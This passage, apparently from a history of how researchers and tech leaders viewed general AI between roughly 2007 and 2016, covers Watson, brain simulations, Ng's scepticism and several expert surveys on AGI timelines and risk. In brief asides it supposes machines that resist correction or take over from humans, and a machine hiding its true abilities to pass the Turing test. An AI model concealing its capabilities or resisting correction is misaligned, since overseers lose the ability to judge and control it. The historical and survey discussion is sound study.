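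The first was chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that no program would beat every human player unless it was generally intelligent. A psychologist who was also a chess champion had persuaded him that experts rely on recognising kinds of position, and Hofstadter thought a program would need the same grasp of abstract concepts. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of moves, without any such grasp. Hofstadter told the engineers that he had been "dead wrong".

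Music upset Hofstadter more. The composer David Cope had written a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), that produced new pieces in the style of dead composers. Hofstadter played one of its mazurkas on his piano, and it sounded enough like Chopin to trouble him deeply. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI. Many of the theory and composition teachers in the audience mistook EMI's for Chopin's.

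EMI may not deserve quite so much alarm. Cope's program analysed a composer's existing scores and recombined what it found, so it could not have written like Chopin without Chopin's scores. The Eastman audience showed that experts can mistake a good imitation for the original, but that is a lower standard than composing something new and great. Still, EMI had no emotions or experience of the world, and Hofstadter had once been ready to stake his life on the claim that a machine would need both to write music like Chopin's.

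Hofstadter was afraid that intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would prove too easy to produce. If a small chip could trivialise minds as subtle as Chopin's, he told Mitchell, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about." Page had cheerfully guessed in his 2007 lecture that the brain's algorithms were not very complicated, and Hofstadter was terrified that something like this might be true.

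Hofstadter's fear is therefore different from the fear of losing control. A machine that reliably obeyed people and stopped when told to would relieve someone who feared losing control. It would not reassure Hofstadter, because an obedient program that wrote great music in seconds would still have diminished what he valued most. Russell and Norvig's textbook likewise lists the loss of people's sense of being unique and the end of the human race as separate concerns.

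Mitchell makes this distinction more sharply than Hofstadter did. Hofstadter also said he was very sceptical of the singularity but worried that Kurzweil might be wrong only about the timing. In that case, he said, "We will be relics", and computers would overtake people before anyone noticed. He feared for humanity's place in the world, which overlaps with the usual concern even though he did not describe machines disobeying anyone. The fear was not new to him, since he had organised public discussions of superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

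According to Mitchell, the engineers looked mystified and even embarrassed. What Hofstadter described was old news to them and did not frighten them. Several predicted that general human-level AI would probably arrive within thirty years, largely because of Google's own progress in deep learning. This startled Mitchell, who had thought human-level AI was more than a century away and had found Kurzweil's books largely ridiculous. Now people she respected were giving dates not very far from his.

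These forecasts are a considerable change from Norvig's joke of 2007, though their dates are no earlier. An audience that had once laughed at putting human-level intelligence in a planning spreadsheet now included people who would defend a date for it. They were a selected group, invited to hear a famous writer on AI, and Mitchell does not say how many "several" was. They may have been calm because they had thought about the risks and decided that people could manage them, or because they had never thought about them much. Outside Google, some machine learning researchers considered the subject premature. *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a LessWrong post about the DeepMind purchase, quotes one who told the technology site Re/code that the field was "a hell of a long way" from needing to worry about the ethics of AI.

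### Page's quarrel with Elon Musk

The best-known story about Page's view of AI comes from Elon Musk, who told it under oath on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had co-founded the laboratory in 2015 and alleged that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He testified that Page had predicted AI would bring utopia, and had called him a "speciesist" when he worried about the risks. Musk told the jury that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, the word meant that Musk cared more about the human species than about an AI that might be sentient. Philosophers had used it for people who give animals' suffering less weight just because the animals are not human.

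This is Musk's account, and he had a motive for telling it, because his case was stronger if he had founded OpenAI out of concern for humanity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk's worries about safety seemed to grow whenever someone else was in charge, and that he was suing because he had lost a struggle for control of OpenAI. Musk also resented losing DeepMind to Google. But the physicist Max Tegmark also reported the insult, writing in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that he had listened to Page and Musk argue and had heard Page use the word. Tegmark was not neutral either, because Musk had given millions of dollars to the institute Tegmark helped to run.

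Accounts also differ on the date. In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015, and a 2023 article in The New York Times puts it at his birthday party that July. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, also from 2023, puts it at his birthday party in 2013. A quarrel in 2013 would have come before Google bought DeepMind and could help explain why Musk tried to stop the purchase. A quarrel in July 2015 would have come five months before OpenAI's launch, which fits Musk's claim that the quarrel led to OpenAI. The two men were friends for years and may well have had the same argument more than once.

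If the story is true, Page took AGI at least as seriously as Musk did. His objection was moral, whereas AI researchers at the time usually replied that such machines were impossible or too far off to discuss. He thought that digital minds might matter as much as human ones, so a future in which they took over from people need not be bad. Hofstadter had pictured much the same future and found it horrifying. Page's view also leaves open whether the particular machines people build would have minds worth valuing, or would treat anyone well, which should matter even to someone who values digital minds as highly as human ones.

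## IBM, Facebook and Baidu: investing in AI while setting general intelligence aside

IBM, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu all spent heavily on AI between 2009 and 2015, and none of them announced AGI as its goal. IBM built a program that won a television quiz show, Facebook set up a deep learning laboratory, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain. Their leading researchers generally thought human-level AI was possible, but considered it too distant to plan for or worried that promises of it would hurt the field. This account relies on papers, talks and interviews, so it does not cover what the companies' executives said about AGI in private.

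### How Watson won at Jeopardy!

In February 2011 millions of Americans watched an IBM computer called Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two greatest champions of *Jeopardy!*. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

Contestants on the show race to press a buzzer and lose money if they answer wrongly, so a good player has to know when not to answer. The clues cover almost any subject and are full of puns. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, reported that the program could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of the clues. Four people at IBM had spent six years on an earlier question-answering system, which got 13 per cent right when the team tried it on 500 old clues.

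David Ferrucci, who led the project, assumed that no single algorithm would solve the problem, so his team combined more than 100 techniques and let them compete. Watson first analysed the clue to identify the type of answer, such as a country or a chess move. It then searched a large offline store of encyclopedias, news articles and books and collected several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cut these to about 100.

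For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again for passages that might support it, and more than 50 programs scored the evidence. One clue read, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson found a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon about the same score, because both names were in the sentence. Another compared the grammar and scored Nixon higher, because the clue described the person who was pardoned. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, one ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

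Finally, a model trained on old clues with known answers weighted these scores and estimated how likely each candidate was to be right. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the best candidate's estimate was high enough. By 2010 it was right on about 85 per cent of the 70 per cent of clues it was most confident about. Winning human players usually got to answer 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 per cent of those. An early version took two hours per clue on one processor, so the engineers spread the work over more than 2,500 cores to answer within a few seconds.

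Watson's most famous mistake was answering "Toronto" in a category called US Cities. According to Northwestern University, Ferrucci explained that the program had learned not to rely on category titles, which often describe the answers loosely, and that Toronto has a team in baseball's American League. Watson assigned the answer low confidence but had to respond, because every player must attempt the last clue of the game.

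### What IBM said Watson was for

Ferrucci said of Watson, "The goal is not to model the human brain," and he did not mind if the program handled language quite differently from people. Baker writes in *The programmer's dilemma*, an extract from his 2011 book about the project, that Ferrucci thought a machine might someday match the human mind. But he had about two years to produce a working quiz player, so he used existing technology.

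In slides also called *Building Watson*, Ferrucci (2010) gave three reasons for the project: it would advance science, be useful to IBM's customers and attract public attention as "The Next Deep Blue". IBM wanted to sell programs that could find answers in a company's documents. Ferrucci's colleagues had needed persuading to pursue even this narrower aim. In *Building the Watson Team* (Ferrucci, 2013), he recalls that most people at IBM thought the project was impossible, and that many of its computer scientists preferred small projects that reliably produced papers.

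Watson was more general than Deep Blue, though far from general. In 2008 the team tested it on questions from a government-backed contest for question-answering systems, which were simpler and came with a different set of documents. It got about 35 per cent right. After engineers spent a few weeks adding components and retraining the model that weighted the scores, Watson got more than 60 per cent right. Much of the design could therefore be reused, but people had to adapt it, and the new task was still answering questions.

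Ferrucci's personal hopes went further than the slides. He said he was "always driven by Star Trek", meaning the ship's computer that talks with the crew, and he wanted to work on dialogue next. A computer that could discuss anything would need much of what people mean by general intelligence, as Larry Page had said of a perfect search engine. But the computer in *Star Trek* is mostly a tool that answers when someone asks, and Ferrucci described a similar future for Watson. The medical version he was planning would offer possible diagnoses and show its evidence, and a doctor would decide.

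Jennings was blunter about what this meant for jobs. He said that quiz show contestant might be the first job Watson made redundant, "but I'm sure it won't be the last." Ferrucci and his colleagues wrote about supporting professionals in fields such as legal compliance, health care and customer service, but a program that supports professionals can also reduce the number an employer needs. Vanderbilt University's *Hal, make room for Watson* (2011) contrasted HAL, the thinking computer in the film *2001*, with the "more modest goals" of researchers who now built systems to enhance human intelligence. Nils Nilsson had complained about this change of aim, but it suited IBM, which in January 2014 announced a $1 billion investment in a Watson business. Medicine proved much harder than the quiz show, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its health data business.

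### The quarrel over a cat's brain

Another group at IBM did talk about building a mind. Dharmendra Modha, the computer scientist who had summarised Page's 2007 lecture on his blog, led a project at the company's laboratory in Almaden, California. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded it, hoping to get computer chips that worked more like brains. In a post of 18 November 2009, Modha (2009) wrote that the field sought "to engineer the mind by reverse engineering the brain".

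He was announcing a computer simulation of 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. IBM gave the rounder figures of 1 billion and 10 trillion. The simulation was larger than a cat's cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its processing, and about 4.5 per cent of the size of a human one. It won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and was 100 to 1,000 times slower than a real brain. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), an announcement by one of IBM's partners, wrongly called it "near real-time".

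Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and copied it to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him calling the announcement a "scam", a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". He argued that Modha's model neurons were far too simple. A real neuron has a tree of branches and many kinds of ion channel, the molecules that control its electrical signals, while Modha had reduced each neuron to a single point that followed a simple equation.

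Markram had reasons to be hard on Modha. He ran a competing project, Blue Brain, which had begun in 2005 as a partnership with IBM, and earlier in 2009 he had promised a simulated human brain within ten years. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book extract published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought the letter cast doubt on the whole enterprise, because Markram had no clear test of success either. Markram's simulated neurons were more realistic than Modha's, but nobody knew how a cortex is wired, so he connected them largely at random.

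Modha had been fairly careful about what the simulation could do. He wrote in his post that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and admitted that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a thinking system. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) says that he kept correcting journalists who called it a cat brain. Their misunderstanding was unsurprising, since his group had titled its paper "The Cat is Out of the Bag".

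The simulation had almost nothing but size in common with a cat's brain, so it was not a cat's mind. Sejnowski (2010), in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, pointed out that neither Modha's model nor Markram's had senses or a way to move. Both also lacked the cerebellum, which organises movement, and the amygdala, which is important for emotion. Their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like anything a cat does. A clearer example, from Seung, is the small worm *C. elegans*. It has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have mapped their connections, but when he wrote nobody had simulated its whole nervous system. A laptop could easily have run the calculations, but researchers lacked a good model of each neuron and did not know whether each connection excited or inhibited the next neuron.

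Google Brain's 2012 network had thousands of times fewer connections than Modha's simulation, and even simpler neurons, but after its engineers trained it on pictures, one of its units responded to cats. Modha's group released a film of activity spreading through the simulated cortex after a stimulus shaped like IBM's logo, and he warned viewers that the simulator was not learning the logo. Hassabis had rejected the idea that detailed simulation was a quick route to AGI, and the evidence of those years supported his view.

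### LeCun's laboratory at Facebook

Facebook announced its AI laboratory on 9 December 2013, with Yann LeCun as director. LeCun, who remained a professor at New York University, said it had an "ambitious, long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence", which was broad enough to include AGI but did not commit Facebook to pursuing it. Early in 2014 Facebook researchers presented DeepFace, a deep network that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person about 97 per cent of the time, almost as well as people can.

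LeCun repeatedly warned against hype. On Reddit in May 2014, he said that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and then could not deliver. Neural networks had suffered twice, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. In February 2015 he told IEEE Spectrum that saying deep learning works like the brain gave it an aura of magic, which he thought dangerous because it led people to make false claims.

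LeCun had lived through one of these collapses, and his count is higher than the usual two AI winters because he included setbacks to particular methods. His warning gives researchers a good reason not to promise AGI by a certain date. It does not show that AGI is impossible or safe, and someone who accepts it could still study the risks quietly. LeCun seems to have recognised this. According to a reader's notes on one of his talks, in the LessWrong discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he thought human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was. He thought people should discuss these issues but not yet act on them, partly because the public overestimated the risk.

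Others at Facebook were bolder, and although AGI was not the company's official goal, it was evidently not a forbidden subject. Mark Zuckerberg had tried to buy DeepMind, and in November 2015 he told Fast Company that he wanted Facebook's systems to be better than people at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years. That month three of LeCun's researchers, Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni, published *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, which proposed teaching a machine through language in a simple simulated world. The machine would start with easy tasks and use what it learned on harder ones, until it could be useful to people in the real world.

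Zuckerberg also put his own money into Vicarious, a Californian start-up that Dileep George and Scott Phoenix had founded in 2010 to pursue general intelligence. In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep programs out, with up to 90 per cent accuracy. Five months later it raised $40 million from investors including Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The company did not publish a full account of its method until 2017, so outsiders could not properly check the claim before then. LeCun distrusted bold announcements from start-ups for this reason. Still, the investment shows that by 2014 a company could openly pursue AGI and attract some of Silicon Valley's best-known investors.

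### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng became Baidu's chief scientist in May 2014, when the company was opening a Silicon Valley research centre with a reported budget of $300 million. His main project was speech recognition. In *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, Harris (2015) described Baidu as a major player in AI alongside Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

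In 2015 reporters kept asking Ng about hostile machines because several famous people had begun to warn about them. He answered that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in a few hundred years people might live on Mars and be dying from overcrowding and pollution, but nobody had landed there yet, so there was nothing useful to do about the problem.

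He thought hostile AI was similarly remote. Existing systems were basic compared with human intelligence, even if they beat people at some tasks, and he guessed that an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, or never. He concluded, "I don't know how to productively work on that." *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes another version of the argument, in which he said there was a big difference between intelligence and sentience and that he saw no realistic path to a sentient machine that turned against people.

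Ng wanted people to worry about jobs instead. He expected machines to displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (InformationWeek, 2015) reports that he considered mass unemployment the worst case. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports him making the same comparison the next year. His complaint was sharper by 2017, when he said that talk of evil AI was helping to whitewash the more serious problem of lost jobs, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

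This was awkward for a technology executive to say, so it is hard to dismiss Ng as protecting his employer. But a society can prepare for unemployment and loss of control at the same time, and the two are related. If machines displaced workers in nearly every field, they would be close to passing Nilsson's employment test for human-level AI. Ng could reply that thousands of narrow programs might displace those workers without any of them being generally intelligent.

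His point about sentience doesn't address the usual worry, which is that a machine with the wrong goal, like the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook, can do harm without being conscious or evil. One reader in the LessWrong discussion similarly objected that programs follow their code, but the code can differ from what the programmers wanted.

The main reply to Ng is that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when AGI will arrive. If the research needed to control it would take thirty years, researchers who start now will be too late only if AGI arrives within thirty years, while those who wait twenty years will be too late if it arrives within fifty. Waiting therefore adds little risk if AGI is almost certainly centuries away, as Ng believed, but he had sat on the AAAI panel, whose members' estimates started at 20 years. According to another reader,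 MIRI's position was that nobody should be confident that there is plenty of time.

The Mars comparison also depends on people seeing the problem coming. A colony would fill up over generations, and the settlers could track its population. An intelligence explosion, if one is possible, might leave people little time after the first warning to correct the machine. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell instead imagined a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. His version fits better because companies were trying to make machines more intelligent, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars.

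Another reader defended Ng by comparing AI to fire. Fire has always burned people, but nobody thinks our ancestors should have avoided it until they had proved it safe. People have used most technologies before proving them safe, which works well when the early accidents are small enough to learn from but is less reassuring for a machine that might resist correction.

Ng's doubt that anyone could yet do useful work is harder to rebut than his timetable. Even Shane Legg, who was far more worried than Ng, thought in 2011 that it was too early for a solid analysis of AGI's safety. But some useful research did not depend on knowing AGI's final design. For example, the verification work that the AAAI panel had asked for would also have been valuable for Baidu's existing software.

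## What researchers answered when they were surveyed

Andrew Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, or never. Polls of researchers give some idea of how typical he was. In a 2006 vote at a Dartmouth meeting, four-fifths thought machines would need more than 50 years to match every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2013 a group of highly cited AI authors typically answered that there was a 50% chance by 2050. These were different people answering different questions, so the gap does not show that anyone changed their mind. But few of those who answered in 2012 and 2013 thought such machines were impossible, and many saw a real chance that the result would be bad for humanity.

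Decades earlier, in 1972, Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists in or close to the field. Most thought human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

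### The vote at Dartmouth in 2006

From 13 to 15 July 2006, Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched AI. Moor (2006), who directed the meeting, wrote in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* that one of its purposes was to project where the field was going. All the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop came, along with other prominent researchers. DARPA paid for 25 young postdoctoral researchers to attend, according to Dartmouth College's programme (2006).

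The audience answered 39 multiple-choice questions over three days, using wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had taken part, later obtained them and published the answers to three questions with Nick Bostrom. One question was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never" and 50 chose "more than 50 years". Only nine thought it could happen within 25 years.

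This is the best evidence from the period that researchers thought AGI impossible or remote, especially since voters were asked for the earliest possible date, which should be sooner than a best guess. But "every other aspect" sets a very high standard. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, suggested that some voters took it to include consciousness. Another vote that day supports his suggestion, as only 15 of 110 people said that nobody would ever understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Many of those who answered "never" to the broader question therefore probably thought a machine could do a person's thinking.

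Muehlhauser also suspected that many voters were students. Müller and Bostrom mention graduate students in the audience, and nobody has published separate results for the established researchers.

### Two polls of people interested in AGI

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the AGI conference. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen said they were active in AI research. The questions covered four milestones: passing the exams of a nine-year-old schoolchild, passing the Turing test, doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human beings. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. When participants asked how long the conversation would be, the surveyors told them to imagine an hour, because a simple chatbot might pass a five-minute test.

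According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for a machine passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. Participants gave machines an even chance of passing the school exams by 2030 and of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. Some thought the Nobel Prize would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to fake human quirks and hide its superior abilities to pass for human.

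The surveyors also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. Four of the 21 put it above 60 per cent in all three cases, but the group disagreed widely.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) concluded that an early arrival of human-level AGI was "not a fringe belief", but a survey of twenty-one people at a conference for AGI researchers cannot show that. The paper also said that its results broadly agreed with the Dartmouth poll, although 81 per cent of the voters there had answered "never" or "more than 50 years". The later academic article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), was more careful and claimed only that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration.

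Bostrom's institute in Oxford polled a similar group on 16 January 2011, at a conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41 per cent of the participants. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10 per cent chance of such a machine, 2050 for 50 per cent and 2150 for 90 per cent. Two people thought it would never happen. Many individual respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences.

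Respondents also estimated the probability that Watson would win *Jeopardy!* four weeks later. The median answer was 64.5 per cent. Watson did win, but their uncertainty about such an imminent contest against two known opponents is a reason not to rely heavily on their forecasts for 2050 or 2150.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted more answers, from people with more varied views. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have put some people off, and asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence". They defined this as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to Nilsson's employment test. Respondents gave the years by which they thought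 there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that such a machine existed, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, the last described in the questionnaire as existential catastrophe.

The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of bold claims about AI. The second group came from the December 2012 AGI conference in Oxford and a companion meeting on AGI's risks. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members had all published research in the field. The fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database.

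| Group | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
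| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The years are medians, and the last column adds the average probabilities for the two worst outcomes. The average year for an even chance was 2081, much later than the median of 2040, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few picked very distant ones.

The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers (42 per cent) behind the bottom row of this table, which people often cite as the opinion of AI experts. Those answers pulled the overall median for an even chance down to 2040, while the median was 2050 for both the most cited authors and the Greek researchers. The AGI group was also more worried, putting the average chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent, compared with 8 per cent among the most cited authors.

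Those authors also expected slower progress after the first such machine than the AGI group did. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of it, and a 50 per cent chance within thirty years. The AGI group's medians were 15 and 90 per cent. The authors' lower two-year figure fits the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but their thirty-year figure suggests that they did not dismiss superintelligence.

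Seven of the 170 respondents, or 4 per cent, said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach one half. Answers to another question suggest that disbelief was more common. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, nearly 18 per cent ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". At Dartmouth, 41 per cent had answered "never" to a more demanding question.

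### The people who did not answer

More than two-thirds of the people Müller and Bostrom approached did not reply. If sceptics were less likely to reply, the published figures overstate how convinced researchers were that artificial general intelligence was coming and how much they worried about it.

The most cited authors show how much this could matter. Twenty-nine of the hundred answered, and their median year for an even chance was 2050, so about 15 must have given that year or an earlier one. Nobody knows what the other 71 thought. If they had the same range of views, about half of the full hundred would have said 2050 or earlier. If only one in five of them would have said so, the total would be about 29 out of 100, and the median for the whole group would be well after 2050. If all 71 would have said "later" or "never", the total would be about 15.

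The same test works for the risk. The 29 authors gave an average of 21 per cent to the two worst outcomes. If the other 71 would have given an average of 5 per cent, the figure for all 100 would be

(29 × 21 + 71 × 5) ÷ 100 ≈ 10 per cent.

Even if all 71 who did not respond had answered zero, the average would be about 6 per cent. A large majority of those surveyed could have been sceptical, but some leading researchers did answer and were worried.

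To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to respond. Two did, and both gave earlier dates than the group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected later dates, but they admitted that the sample was too small to be confident. The sample also leaves out the 15 who ignored the personal emails, who may well have been the most dismissive.

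At least one sceptic refused to take part on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and ignored the failure of all work in AI. The invitation may have put off others who agreed with him, since it stated that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. However, it also urged people to reply if they found the exercise futile.

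Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that the AGI group had skewed the overall result. In early 2017 he put the same definition to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that the median date for an even chance was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists. Walsh also asked 548 readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, and their median was 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's overall figure. He did not report how many experts ignored his questionnaire, so his results may have a similar bias. But they suggest that mainstream researchers expected AGI more than twenty years later than the often-quoted 2040, though still within the century.

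### Kruel's email interviews

In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers questions about AGI and its risks for the website LessWrong, asking for their reasons as well as their dates. His *Interview series on risks from AI* lists many people, including Shane Legg. Of the 37 people interviewed, 20 gave a full set of dates, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. AGI researchers were again heavily represented. Most of the 37 nevertheless thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, put the probability at zero and called the idea ludicrous, while Michael Dyer was certain that people would lose their dominance to machines.

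Nils Nilsson, who had complained that his colleagues feared for their respectability, gave some of the fullest answers. Kruel posted them under his username, XiXiDu. Nilsson replaced the vague term "human-level" with his employment test and asked when AI would do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thought a machine at that level would have a 90 per cent chance of making itself superhuman within five years. He wrote that researchers should start working on safety at once and spend vastly more on it as AGI came closer.

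Nilsson gave badly made AI only a 0.01 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, and thought terrorists with nuclear weapons were a greater danger. LessWrong readers found this hard to reconcile with his other answers. One suggested that machines built to do jobs would be more limited than AGI and would have no reason to take over. This could be true of the first machines, but it does not explain why Nilsson worried so little about the superhuman machines he expected soon afterwards.

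Peter Bentley of University College London found the whole discussion "a little silly" and wished researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog. He argued that evolution had shaped the human brain over billions of years, so an artificial brain would need a similar history to resemble it. Even if so, a machine could be dangerous without resembling a brain, and Bentley accepted that one could be clever in other ways. He also thought intelligent machines would be friendly, because people are such effective killers that it would be stupid to get in their way. That argument does not apply to a machine that expects to win, as Carl Shulman had acknowledged of a similar one. The danger Bentley saw was that people would rely too much on a stupid AI.

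David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina had wondered about such questions for a long time and was surprised that people weren't more concerned. He was not worried himself, because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher, had no idea when human-level AI would arrive. He said awareness of the risks was low because the technology was well behind past predictions, so people worried less about it. Neither man said that AGI was impossible or would be safe. Both had more immediate concerns, which a poll that asked only for a date would not have shown.

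Some of the people Kruel approached declined to take part. One felt too poorly informed to give a firm opinion in public, but said they might be "more forthcoming" in private in a bar. Another cited the policies of the company that had bought their business. Because people had reasons like these for declining, it is hard to know how many of those who ignored the other surveys were sceptics.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

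In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of Horvitz's 2008 panel who now ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to correct the impression left by Müller and Bostrom's survey. That March the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

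Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

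Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted the answer of one of the field's most worried researchers as evidence that researchers were not worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that many people expect the worst effects of climate change to be more than 25 years away and are concerned about them now. Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either. He thought the experts he had surveyed gave too little probability to late dates.

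Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm. Dafoe and Russell noted that more than half of the most cited authors who responded gave at least a 15 per cent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Of the 100 most cited people in AI, 29 responded, so at least 15 of the 100 held this view.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll measured. It does show that these fellows did not expect superintelligence soon, and that a quarter of them did not expect it at all. Müller and Bostrom had found much less outright disbelief, but they had asked about a machine that can do most jobs, which is easier to achieve than superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell slightly overstated their case when they said Etzioni could just as easily have claimed that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. The form had no box for "probably never" or "don't know", so some who chose "more than 25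 years" may have been far from certain that superintelligence would ever arrive.

In his response, dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and repeated that scientists should base statements about AI risk on data. He did not defend his use of the 25-year cutoff.

### Expert forecasts in 2026

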